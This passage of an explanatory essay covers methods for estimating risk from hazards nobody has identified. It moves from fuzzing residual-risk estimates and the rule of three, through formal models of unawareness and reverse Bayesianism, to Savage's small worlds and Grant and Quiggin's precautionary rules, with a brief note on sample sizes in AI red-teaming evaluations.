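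The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The next new type could be a tripping hazard or an explosion. A hazard that causes one report in a million adds a millionth to the estimate, even if that report describes the loss of the whole plant.

The best-developed safety use is in fuzzing, where a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each input as an animal caught in a rainforest and each kind of program behaviour as a species. An input that exposes a new vulnerability also produces new behaviour, so the chance that the next input produces new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a new vulnerability. A tester can report this limit even after a week in which the fuzzer found no vulnerabilities. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that the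 errors in the estimates were reasonably small and shrank as testing went on.

Fuzzing still fits the assumptions imperfectly. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a given error rises during an AFL campaign, because AFL creates inputs by modifying earlier ones that reached new code. A single input can also reach many new pieces of code. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a hypothetical program in which, after 99 inputs, four pieces of code have been seen only once, for an estimate of 4 per cent. The hundredth input follows a long path that raises the number to 1,021 and the estimate to 1,021 per cent. Counting instead the three inputs that contain something seen only once gives a sensible 3 per cent. On real programs, a tester who waited for the ordinary estimate to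 fall below a threshold wasted seven times as much time as one who used the corrected version. Overestimating in this way wastes time but is safer than the underestimates common in capture-recapture.

The result also depends on whose behaviour produced the data. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the fuzzing estimate to attackers with no more than roughly the tester's resources. Similarly, reports from a plant in normal operation show how often to expect surprises in normal operation, but they may be a poor guide to an emergency shutdown.

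### The rule of three

Suppose the engineers start an emergency pump 300 times and it never fails. If it failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A failure rate above 1 per cent would make such a clean record rarer still. In general, the failure rate p that gives n successes a 5 per cent chance solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large n the solution is close to:

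p = 3 / n

If a failure has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30, so that a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster would remember that the risk could still be 3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure.

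Unlike the other two methods, the rule doesn't require anyone to sort hazards into types. A pump that has started 300 times without failing has avoided every cause of failure that could have shown up in those starts, including causes the engineers have never thought of. A long record without failures is therefore useful to a manager who distrusts the register.

But the trials have to be independent. If the 300 starts are 30 different situations repeated ten times each, and repeating a situation always gives the same result, the engineers have only 30 trials and the bound is 10 per cent. The same problem arises in AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts near-duplicate attacks as less than one attack each when it calculates an effective sample size.

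The conditions of use must also resemble the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that rewording a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a bound from one wording can't be applied to another. The study combines estimates from many requests to approximate the risk on unseen ones. This resembles Good-Turing, but it estimates the risk of harmful answers rather than new kinds of harm. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories its attacks triggered, so even a full score can't be used to estimate whether there is a seventh.

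Adding several bounds together can overstate the risk. If the manager adds up 1 per cent bounds for ten different pump failures, the total is 10 per cent, even though the same 300 clean starts limit the chance of at least one of the ten occurring to 1 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that these accumulated overestimates can distort comparisons between options.

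### Hazards that no search could have revealed

A second plant could be identical except for five extra hazards that neither team could have found and that could not yet have caused an incident or a test failure. Both managers would have the same notes, 200 reports and 300 clean starts. Any formula that uses only those data would give both managers the same answer, so it cannot detect the extra five.

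In capture-recapture, a hazard that neither team could find appears on neither list, so N includes only hazards the teams could find. In Good-Turing, a hazard that has had no chance to cause an incident adds nothing to the number of types seen once. A seal that takes ten years to perish will pass any number of one-year tests, and each pass lowers the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate.

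The rare hazards on a list may not indicate how many hazards the search could not reach. Böhme argues that the rare species a fuzzer has discovered explain those still undiscovered, but only for species within the fuzzer's search space. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach, and that there is no general way to decide which code that is. Adding searchers of the same kind may not help. When ten AI models looked for known vulnerabilities in *HoF-Bench* (2026), all ten found the same 21 and none found another 11, which the researchers could count only because someone had already discovered them.

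A different search can find some hazards that the original one couldn't. The engineers could age a seal artificially in an oven, or run the cooling system in a cold chamber. They could then make a new estimate from the results, but it would still leave out any hazards that these tests can't reveal.

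## Reasoning about possibilities nobody has considered

A manager can't allow for hazards that nobody has thought of by giving each one a very small probability, because people can only assign a probability to a hazard they have in mind. An engineer who thinks there is a one in a million chance that a new cleaning agent will react with the residue in a tank also thinks there is a 999,999 in a million chance that it won't. She could say what odds she would accept on a bet, and she would raise her estimate if a test tube of the mixture got hot. An engineer who is unaware of the possible reaction has no estimate either way, and asking her for one would make her aware of it.

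Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations rule out the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't. They also distinguish failing to foresee something from failing to understand it. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS because she did not foresee such a disease, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

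### The impossibility theorem

Economists usually describe what a person knows with a state space, a set S of states that are each a complete way the world could be. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true, so "the cleaning agent reacts with the residue" is the set of states in which it does. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the engineer knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. For events E and F, ¬E is the set of states not in E, E ∩ F is the set of states in both, and E ⊆ F means that every state in E is also in F. The empty event, ∅, contains no states.

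Dekel and colleagues impose three axioms on unawareness:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If the engineer is unaware of the reaction, she doesn't know that it happens, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of this particular reaction.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of the reaction, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

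They then add an assumption about knowledge called necessitation, K(S) = S. The event S is true in every state, so it stands for any tautology, such as "either it is raining or it isn't". Necessitation means the engineer always knows the tautology.

Schipper sets out the proof in four steps:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility, with the event U(E) in place of E.
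3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S), by KU introspection. Since K(U(E)) is empty, ¬K(U(E)) contains every state.
4. ¬K(S) = ∅, by necessitation. Since K(S) contains every state, no states remain outside it.

So U(E) is a subset of the empty event, which means there is no state in which the engineer is unaware of E. Since E could be any event, she is never unaware of anything.

The problem arises in step 3. By KU introspection, "the engineer doesn't know that she is unaware of the reaction" is true in every state. "Either it is raining or it isn't" is also true in every state, so the two statements correspond to the same set of states. A standard model attaches knowledge to sets of states, so an engineer who knows one statement must know the other. But a real engineer can know that it is either raining or not without ever having thought of the reaction.

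The model still fails when necessitation is replaced with a weaker assumption. One such assumption is monotonicity, which says that anyone who knows an event also knows whatever follows from it. The first three steps still show that an engineer who is unaware of E doesn't know the tautology. Since the tautology follows from every event, monotonicity implies that she can't know any event. A milder assumption requires only that someone who is aware of an event knows the tautologies about it. Dekel and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

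Before 1998, several economists hoped to model unawareness by keeping the state space and letting people reason badly about their own knowledge. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a story about Sherlock Holmes. A dog barks at any human intruder, and a cat howls at any canine one. Watson recognises an intruder when he hears the animal, but he infers nothing from silence. On a quiet night he doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. This happens only on the quiet night, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "there was no intruder", and Watson is aware of that event. The model therefore makes him aware of his own unawareness, which AU introspection rules out. Watson can imagine a burglar, but he fails to infer from the silence that none came.

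Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the assumptions that every statement is either true or false in every state and that knowledge of a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. A standard model uses the same states to describe the world as the analyst sees it and as the engineer sees it. If the engineer has never thought of the reaction, the states in her mind should leave it out, so that statements about it are neither true nor false there.

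### State spaces of different sizes

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the theorem by using several state spaces instead of one. Schipper illustrates the approach with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower the value by $20 a share, and the potential buyer knows that an innovation might raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility the other knows about.

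The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit with innovation or no innovation. Two smaller spaces have two states each, one space covering only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The smallest space has a single state that covers neither. Each state in a richer space corresponds to a less detailed state in each poorer space. For example, "lawsuit and innovation" becomes "lawsuit" in the space that leaves out the innovation.

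Whatever the true state is, the owner considers only the two states in the lawsuit space possible, and he is uncertain about the lawsuit because he considers them both possible. He is unaware of the innovation because neither state specifies whether there is one. No probability, however small, could represent his unawareness, because his space contains no event to which he could assign it.

The proof now fails at step 3. "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true only in states whose descriptions include the innovation, since it has no truth value in the others. It is no longer the same event as "the lawsuit either happens or it doesn't", so the owner can know that tautology while remaining unaware of the innovation. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* stays closer to the standard approach but also uses partial states, which leave some matters open.

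This solves the logical problem, but the owner in the example doesn't suspect that anything is missing. A manager with a hazard register usually does, so a useful model has to allow for that suspicion.

### Doubting that one has considered every object

In *Object-Based Unawareness*, Board and Chung (2007) treat unawareness as a relation between a person and an object. In their example, a legislator who has never thought of a particular loophole in a law may still know that the law has some loopholes.

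The model gives each state its own set of real objects, so a person can be unsure how many there are. Suppose an engineer has considered a pump, a tank and a pipe, and has correctly judged that none of them is dangerous. She thinks the plant may contain only these objects, or may also contain a dangerous one that has never occurred to her. "No object I have considered is dangerous" is true in both cases, so she knows it. "No object is dangerous" is false if the further object exists, so she doesn't know that. To infer the second statement from the first, she needs the premise that she has considered every object, which Reiter called domain closure and which she can't establish by inspecting the same three objects again.

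A logic can easily rule out doubt about whether one has missed something. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, found this fault in their own earlier logic. That logic could describe family doctors who know that specialists are aware of things that could help a patient and that they themselves are not aware of. But it used the same language for every possible world, and a person was aware of the same sentences in every world she considered possible. The claim "I am aware of every sentence" was therefore either true in all those worlds or false in all of them, so she always knew whether she had missed something. Halpern and Rêgo fixed this by letting the language differ between worlds, so that she can consider possible both a world in which her vocabulary covers everything and one in which it doesn't.

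Board and Chung apply their model to the dispute over whether to add a Bill of Rights to the American constitution. James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that enumerating rights would be "not only useless, but dangerous", because readers would conclude that the government could impair any right not on the list. He was objecting to a closed-world reading of a list whose drafters could not be sure they had thought of everything. A contractor makes the same inference when he treats every procedure missing from a hazard register as safe.

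The object-based approach has a weakness when the objects are familiar and the danger lies in combining them. Under Board and Chung's axioms, anyone who is aware of every object that a fact mentions is also aware of the fact. An engineer who has thought about the cleaning agent and the residue, but never about the two together, would count as aware that they might react. Board and Chung accept that some readers will think they have taken the idea too far. One could treat the reaction as an object too, but then somebody has to decide which combinations count as objects.

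### Learning from past surprises

Under these models, a person can coherently suspect that something is missing, but the models don't provide a reason to suspect it. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) look for that reason in experience.

Grant and Quiggin model decisions as a game in which players may be unaware of some of the moves available to themselves, to others or to nature. At each turn, a player perceives a reduced version of the game that leaves out every course of events she has not considered. She believes whatever is true in all the remaining courses of events that fit her information. They prove that such a player can never believe that there is a proposition of which she is unaware. She could look for one only among the propositions about her version of the game, and she is aware of all of those because they describe courses of events she has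 considered. She therefore believes that she is aware of everything, however much her version leaves out.

The manager would be in the same position after dividing all the probability of an accident among the 25 listed hazards. That leaves none for an unlisted hazard, and the manager could not discover this omission through any calculation with those 25 figures.

The result depends on how the model represents unawareness, which is why Halpern and Rêgo's doctors can hold a belief that Grant and Quiggin's players cannot. Grant and Quiggin point out that their proof doesn't apply to an older approach by the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which gives each state a separate list of the sentences a person is aware of. In that approach, people can implicitly know things they aren't aware of. Schipper finds this hard to interpret and compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he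 knows the theory of relativity but isn't aware of it.

Grant and Quiggin conclude that players have to supplement deduction within the game with induction. In their definition, historical induction supports a proposition for a player if she believes that it was true at some time in the past and doesn't believe that it was ever false. Suppose the engineers hadn't thought of the cleaning agent's reaction in 2019, and a supplier told them about it in 2021. They now believe that they were unaware of something in 2019, and they don't believe there was ever a time when they were unaware of nothing. Historical induction therefore supports the claim that they are unaware of something today.

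People can reach the same conclusion by noticing what others have overlooked. The buyer of the firm can see that the owner has not thought of the innovation, and may infer that he himself has probably missed something. Grant and Quiggin compare their reasoning to the philosopher Larry Laudan's argument that a scientific theory's success is poor evidence of its truth, because many successful theories have turned out to be false.

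The argument is sensible but proves less than it seems to. Players in the model never forget a possibility, so their awareness can only grow, and a single discovery is enough to support the claim permanently. Nothing can count against it later, because no player can know that it was false. The engineers would have the same support after 20 years without a surprise as after 20 years with one every month. A manager should draw very different expectations from those two records, and would under the Good-Turing method, whose estimate falls as new reports repeat known types of hazard. Grant and Quiggin also admit that perfect memory is an unreasonable assumption for people with limited powers of reasoning. At a real plant, engineers retire and take their knowledge with them.

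The claim is also too general to be of much use. The engineers have certainly never considered some things, such as the chemistry of the paint on the canteen wall. The manager needs to know whether anything they have not considered matters for the decision at hand. Grant and Quiggin call a proposition relevant if its truth or falsity affects the value of the rest of the game. Experience can be evidence either that a player has missed something relevant or that she has not. For example, if every past surprise came to her attention at least five moves before it could happen, and the present decision will be over in four, she has inductive grounds for thinking that she has considered everything relevant. Grant and Quiggin base rules for precaution on such judgements.

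The manager could apply the idea by reviewing the plant's last 40 modifications and counting those in which something nobody had considered affected the outcome. If there were three, the manager could expect roughly a 7.5 per cent chance of such a surprise with the next modification, provided it is similar to the earlier ones. Unlike the claim that something has been overlooked somewhere, this estimate would fall if the next 100 modifications went as expected.

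### Changing probabilities after a discovery

Suppose there was a fire at a plant. An engineer can think of three possible causes and assumes that only one of them was responsible. She gives 50 per cent to an overheated reactor, 30 per cent to a corroded pipe and 20 per cent to a stuck valve. Then a colleague mentions that the new cleaning agent might have reacted with residue in the tank. She had never considered this, and now gives it a 20 per cent chance of being the cause.

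Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step. It describes how to redistribute probability among possibilities that a person already has in mind, and the reaction was not one of them. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, propose a rule for it, which they derive from axioms about how a person's choices before and after a discovery should fit together. The new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios among the old ones stay the same. If the new possibility gets probability q, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − q:

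| Cause of the fire | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated reactor | 50% | 40% |
| Corroded pipe | 30% | 24% |
| Stuck valve | 20% | 16% |
| Reaction with cleaning agent | not considered | 20% |

The ratio of the first three causes is 5 to 3 to 2 in both columns. The name comes from ordinary Bayesian updating, which runs this process backwards. If a laboratory later rules out the reaction, the engineer divides the other three figures by 0.8 and gets her original probabilities back. Grant and Quiggin make the same assumption in their model. When a player is unaware of one of nature's moves, the other moves keep the same relative probabilities as in the full game.

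The rule is attractive because a new possibility often doesn't affect how the old ones compare. But the rule doesn't determine q. The engineer could have given the reaction 1 per cent or 90 per cent and still preserved every ratio. So the rule doesn't help a manager decide how much probability to set aside for a hazard before anyone has thought of it.

Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, shows that you can't always preserve every ratio between probabilities when a new possibility comes to mind. In her example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also think the singer is equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there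 might be another tenant. If Bob and "a tenant" must each remain as likely as the landlord, then Bob must be exactly as likely as "a tenant", which leaves no probability for the other tenant.

The same thing happens with the fire. Before the discovery, the overheated reactor was the only chemical cause the engineer had considered, so "a chemical cause" also had a probability of 50 per cent, and its ratio to the corroded pipe was 5 to 3. Afterwards, the reactor and the reaction together have 60 per cent, so the ratio of "a chemical cause" to the corroded pipe is 5 to 2, although the ratio for the reactor alone is still 5 to 3 in the table.

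One defense of the rule is to apply it only to the most specific causes. That is reasonable here, but the engineer must then decide which descriptions to carry over. She can't use her old probabilities to decide, because "overheated reactor" and "chemical cause" covered exactly the same cases. The impossibility theorem had a similar problem because it treated two statements as interchangeable if they were true in the same states.

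Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, raise a different objection. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now rightly think an affair is much less likely, relative to friendship, than you did before. The ratio between the two old possibilities has changed because the new one gives innocent friends a reason to meet in secret.

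A discovery at the plant could work in the same way. Suppose the engineer at first thought that the overheated reactor and the corroded pipe were equally likely causes of the fire, and that a heat alarm would sound in 90 per cent of fires from the reactor but only 10 per cent of fires from the pipe. The alarm sounded, so she favoured the reactor by 9 to 1. She then realised that solvent leaking from the pipe could react with the cleaning agent and give off heat, so the alarm would sound in 45 per cent of fires from the pipe. The ratio should fall to 2 to 1, but reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 9 to 1.

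The rule is therefore best treated as a default for when a discovery adds a separate possibility without changing how well the old ones explain the evidence. Experiments can test whether people follow it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The engineer could also have left room for the discovery in advance. In *Scientific Inference* (1970), Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis to the ones scientists have formulated, much like the register's entry for "all other problems". Suppose that before her colleague spoke, she had given 40 per cent to the reactor, 24 per cent to the pipe, 16 per cent to the valve and 20 per cent to "something else". When she learns of the reaction, she can move, say, 12 of those 20 percentage points to it and keep 8 for causes nobody has thought of yet, without having to change the other three figures.

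She has to get the 20 per cent from somewhere. Past records may help, since the share of earlier fires that turned out to have an entirely new kind of cause is a rough guide, subject to the limits of the Good-Turing method. But evidence poses a harder problem. Suppose she learns that the pressure alarm sounded just before the fire. To update her probabilities, she needs the likelihood of this evidence under each hypothesis, meaning the chance that the alarm would have sounded if that hypothesis were true. Let these chances be 90 per cent for the reactor, 10 per cent for the pipe and 50 per cent for the valve. With x for the chance under "something else", Bayes' rule gives:

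P(something else | alarm) = 0.2x / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.2x) = 0.2x / (0.464 + 0.2x)

The answer depends heavily on x:

| Chance of the alarm under "something else" | Probability of "something else" after the alarm | Probability of the overheated reactor after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 77% |
| 50% | 18% | 64% |
| 100% | 30% | 54% |

The engineer has no good way to choose a row. She would need to know what the unconsidered causes are, because x is an average over all of them, weighted by probability. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990) considered the question intractable for scientific theories, because answering it would require predicting the future history of science.

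Salmon's solution was to compare the named hypotheses only with one another. After the alarm, the reactor is 4.5 times as likely as the valve whatever the value of x, because the term for "something else" cancels out of the ratio. That ratio may be all the engineer needs to decide which part to inspect first. But it can't support a manager's claim that nothing else can go wrong, because that claim is about the catch-all itself.

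## Deciding within a simplified model of the world

The plant manager has to decide how to run the plant even though nobody can say how much weight "all other problems" deserves. The usual approach is to find the best option using only the 25 hazards on the register. This can still lead to the right decision, because an unlisted hazard matters to the choice only if it changes which option is best.

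### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of such decisions in 1954. It describes the states the world might be in, the consequences a person might experience, and the acts open to that person, each of which leads to some consequence in every state. In his example, you are making an omelette and have five good eggs in a bowl, but the sixth egg may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A rotten egg in the bowl would ruin the other five. Using the saucer prevents that but leaves you with a saucer to wash. You decide how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much you care about each consequence, then choose the act with the best average result.

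This analysis leaves out almost everything else that could happen that day. Savage used two proverbs to explain why. Taken to its limit, "look before you leap" would require you to choose a plan for your whole life now, with a response ready for everything that might happen. Savage thought this was ridiculous, because nobody could plan even a picnic that way. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" lets you deal with one problem at a time. He combined the two by isolating a problem small enough to think through completely, which he called a small world, and applying the first proverb within it.

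Savage could not say how to choose a small world, and believed it took judgement and experience. One difficulty is that the consequences in a small world are themselves uncertain. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible, or keep his $1,000. Jones seems to know exactly what he would get in each case, but the convertible is worth more if he manages to take a holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill. Savage also found that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. He gave a condition that ruled this out, but nobody could check it without modelling the full world as well. He thought the danger was remote, but admitted that the lack of a usable test called for caution.

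Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that later economists forgot the restriction to small worlds. He compares them to people who insist that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, which is very nearly true of a triangle drawn in a field but false of one that covers a large part of the earth's surface. Binmore reads Savage as expecting people to work out in advance how they would respond to any new information, and to revise their opinions until they were consistent. In a large world, people examine likely events closely and unlikely ones hardly at all. When an unlikely event happens, it can be sensible to think again from the start, which Bayes' rule does not allow for.

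*Defeasible Decisions* and *The Bounded Bayesian*, both from 2013, discuss decisions made with a small model of the world. According to *Defeasible Decisions*, Savage assumed that a person's model already takes everything else into account implicitly, so spelling out more detail could never change the choice. The paper accepts that added detail can change the choice and recommends enlarging the model over time. *The Bounded Bayesian* treats a small model as an approximation to a larger one that the person would prefer to use but can't compute. It asks what could justify using decision theory in the small model if the formal arguments for the theory assume consistency across the large one.

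### When the best choice in the small world is best overall

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, compare someone who has considered only part of a problem with someone who has considered all of it. They show that the first person's best choice is still part of the best overall plan if two conditions, separability and independence, hold.

Separability concerns utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person. Let u_r be the utility of the part of the problem she has considered, and u_u the utility of the part she hasn't. The total utility must have the form:

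u = u_r + u_u + k × u_r × u_u

Here k is a constant, and 1 + k × u_r and 1 + k × u_u must both be positive. The considered part, u_r, may depend only on choices and events she has considered, and u_u only on those she hasn't. Independence means that learning about the events she has considered must not change her probabilities for the others.

The proof is easiest when k is zero, because the two utilities then add up. The expected total is the expected value of u_r plus the expected value of u_u, even if the two utilities aren't independent. The choices she considers affect only u_r, so the best of them stays best whatever happens to u_u.

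When k isn't zero, the formula can be rewritten as a product:

1 + k × u = (1 + k × u_r) × (1 + k × u_u)

If the two parts are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. If k is positive, the person wants the largest possible product. Both factors are positive, so she should make each as large as she can, which for the first factor means maximising the expected value of u_r, as she would in the small world. If k is negative, she wants the smallest possible product, but the first factor is smallest when the expected value of u_r is largest, so her choice is the same.

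Grant and Quiggin's example is a person with constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that her dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money she already has. Her utility for an amount of money c is 1 − e^(−αc), where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. If the considered and unconsidered parts are amounts of money that are added together, the formula holds with k = −1.

A case with invented numbers shows why such a person needs independence. The plant can sell steam to a neighbour under a fixed contract worth $4 million, or under a variable contract that pays $10 million if gas is expensive and nothing if it is cheap. The two outcomes are equally likely. With α at 0.1 per million dollars, the manager would value the variable contract at $3.8 million and choose the fixed one. But the manager hasn't considered that the plant also has an even chance of saving $10 million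 on its raw materials.

| Unconsidered saving on raw materials | Value with fixed contract | Value with variable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $4.0 million | $3.8 million |
| Unrelated to the price of gas | $7.8 million | $7.6 million |
| Occurs exactly when gas is cheap | $7.8 million | $10.0 million |

If the saving is unrelated to gas prices, it adds the same value to both contracts. If it comes exactly when gas is cheap, the variable contract guarantees the plant $10 million, so the manager has picked the wrong contract. A manager who cared only about the average would have chosen the variable contract in every row, because it pays $5 million on average.

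### A choice between two processes

Hazards more often cause trouble by violating separability. Suppose the manager can keep the plant's old process or switch to one that uses a new solvent. The listed hazards have an expected cost of $5 million a year under the old process and $3 million under the new one. An unlisted hazard also has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $200 million loss, which adds $4 million to the expected annual cost of any process it affects.

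| Processes the unlisted hazard affects | Cost of old process | Cost of new process | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5 million | $3 million | New |
| Both | $9 million | $7 million | New |
| Only the new one | $5 million | $7 million | Old |
| Only the old one | $9 million | $3 million | New |

If the hazard can occur under either process, the manager underestimates both costs but still chooses correctly. If it can occur only under the new process, the manager chooses wrongly. These costs add up, so independence is irrelevant. The error arises because the choice of process determines whether the plant is exposed to a hazard the manager hasn't considered.

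Ignoring an unlisted hazard is therefore sure to be harmless only when the choice doesn't change exposure to it. If the change is small, the manager may still choose correctly. If switching raised the chance of the $200 million accident by half a percentage point, it would add $1 million to the expected cost of the new process, which would still be cheaper. If it raised the chance by a full percentage point, the two processes would have the same expected cost.

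The same register can also be good enough for one decision and not for another. Suppose the plant earns $6 million a year before the cost of accidents. Going by the register, running the new process is $3 million a year better than closing the plant. But if the unlisted hazard affects both processes, the plant loses an average of $1 million a year with the new process and more with the old one. The new process is still the better of the two, but closing the plant is better than running either, because it removes the exposure to the hazard.

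The manager can't check how exposed each process is to every unlisted hazard, but can ask what would stay the same under either one. Both processes use the same building beside the same river, so an unforeseen flood would probably do similar damage under either. The new solvent would touch every seal, pump and drain, so a hazard involving any of them could easily affect only one process. This test can fail, since a flood might also wash the new solvent into the town's water supply. But it indicates where further searching is most likely to change the decision.

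Grant and Quiggin describe their conditions as "quite stringent". Telling someone about more possibilities may help her if the conditions fail, but if they hold, it only gives her more to think about, because her choice will stay the same. Grant and Quiggin also extend the result to someone who discovers new possibilities one after another. If the conditions hold at every step, she can look back at an earlier decision and still consider it the best one, given the information she had then.

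### Precautionary rules

Someone who suspects that the conditions fail needs another way to decide. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, propose limiting the options before applying ordinary decision theory. They start from the precautionary principle, a widely used but disputed guide to environmental policy. The 1998 Wingspread conference statement advised taking precautions against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect.

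The model has a project, a possible study, and a hazard the decision maker hasn't considered. Suppose a project at the plant would bring in $10 million. The manager knows it has a 20 per cent chance of causing $20 million of damage, so it seems to be worth $6 million on average. But one project in five carries an unconsidered hazard that would raise the damage to $300 million, with the same 20 per cent chance. With that hazard included, the average result is a loss of $5.2 million. A study costing $1 million would reveal whether this project carries the hazard.

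| Plan | Value as the manager sees it | Value with the unconsidered hazard included |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | $6 million | −$5.2 million |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless the hazard turns up | $5 million | $3.8 million |

A manager who relied on the calculation in the middle column would never order the study, because it appears to cost $1 million and reveal nothing that could change the decision. An argument for the study has to come from outside the calculation. Grant and Quiggin base theirs on historical induction, which means using past surprises to infer how likely another one is.

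Grant and Quiggin's strong rule applies when there is a secure option, meaning one not subject to surprises. It excludes any plan if past experience supports the claim that an unconsidered event could leave the decision maker worse off than the secure option would. Here the secure option is to reject the project. The rule excludes approving it, and it also excludes the study, because the manager could pay $1 million for the study and then have to reject the project anyway. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that it seems perverse for a rule meant to encourage caution to forbid finding out more.

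Their modified rule allows a plan that is open to unfavourable surprises if the decision maker can add a fallback option. The fallback must limit the loss from a surprise to less than the plan would gain without one. With the study, the manager gains $5 million if nothing turns up and loses $1 million if something does, so the plan qualifies. A pilot project could serve the same purpose. The manager might try the new solvent in one small tank, well away from the others, before using it across the plant.

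Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified rule does better on average than the strong one if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. In the example, if the probability of a surprise is q, the plan is worth at least 5(1 − q) − q million dollars. Because the gain is larger than the loss, this is positive whenever q is below 1/2, and with these figures it stays positive until q reaches 5/6.

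The proof assumes that the fallback works. In the example, the study always reveals the hazard if it exists. If it found the hazard only half the time, the manager would approve half of the dangerous projects and the plan would lose $1.2 million on average, so rejecting the project outright would be better. With these numbers, the study must find the hazard, if it exists, at least 62 per cent of the time for the plan to be worth more than rejection. A fallback that depends on noticing the hazard in time therefore has the same weakness as the register. A fallback that limits the damage whatever the cause, such as keeping only a small quantity of solvent on site, depends less on foresight.

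### The burden of proof

The company that proposes a project often wouldn't suffer the damage it might cause. Grant and Quiggin extend the model to include a proponent, who receives the benefit and pays for any study, and a regulator, who cares about everyone affected. If the regulator approves projects unless someone has shown them to be dangerous, even a proponent who suspects that something is wrong has no reason to order a study, because it would cost money and could only change the decision from approval to rejection.

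If the regulator instead follows the precautionary principle and rejects unstudied projects, the proponent has an incentive to pay for a study. With the numbers above, a proponent who does so has an 80 per cent chance of earning $9 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million, for an average gain of $7 million. A proponent who doesn't gets nothing. Grant and Quiggin therefore interpret the principle as placing the burden of proof on the proponent, as the Wingspread statement and some legal rules also do.

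In this model the regulator sees whatever the study reveals. In practice, the proponent chooses who carries out the study and how hard they look, and profits if they find nothing. A regulator who places the burden of proof on the proponent therefore also has to judge the study's coverage. Otherwise the proponent can meet the burden with a short list of hazards from a careless search.

### Sunstein's objection

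The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that strong versions of the principle forbid every course of action, including regulation and inaction, because all of them carry some risk. Rejecting the new solvent, for instance, means that workers stay exposed to the old one. In a passage that Grant and Quiggin quote, Sunstein complained that the principle "leads in no direction at all". He argued that it gives guidance only if people ignore some of the risks, and that standard risk analysis would produce better results on average.

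Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, reply that their strong rule forbids exposure to surprises, not to risk. The old solvent may cause a known number of illnesses each year, and the manager can weigh those against other drawbacks as usual. The rule excludes only options whose possible consequences the manager doesn't understand. As long as at least one option is free of surprises, the manager can follow the rule and still have an option to choose.

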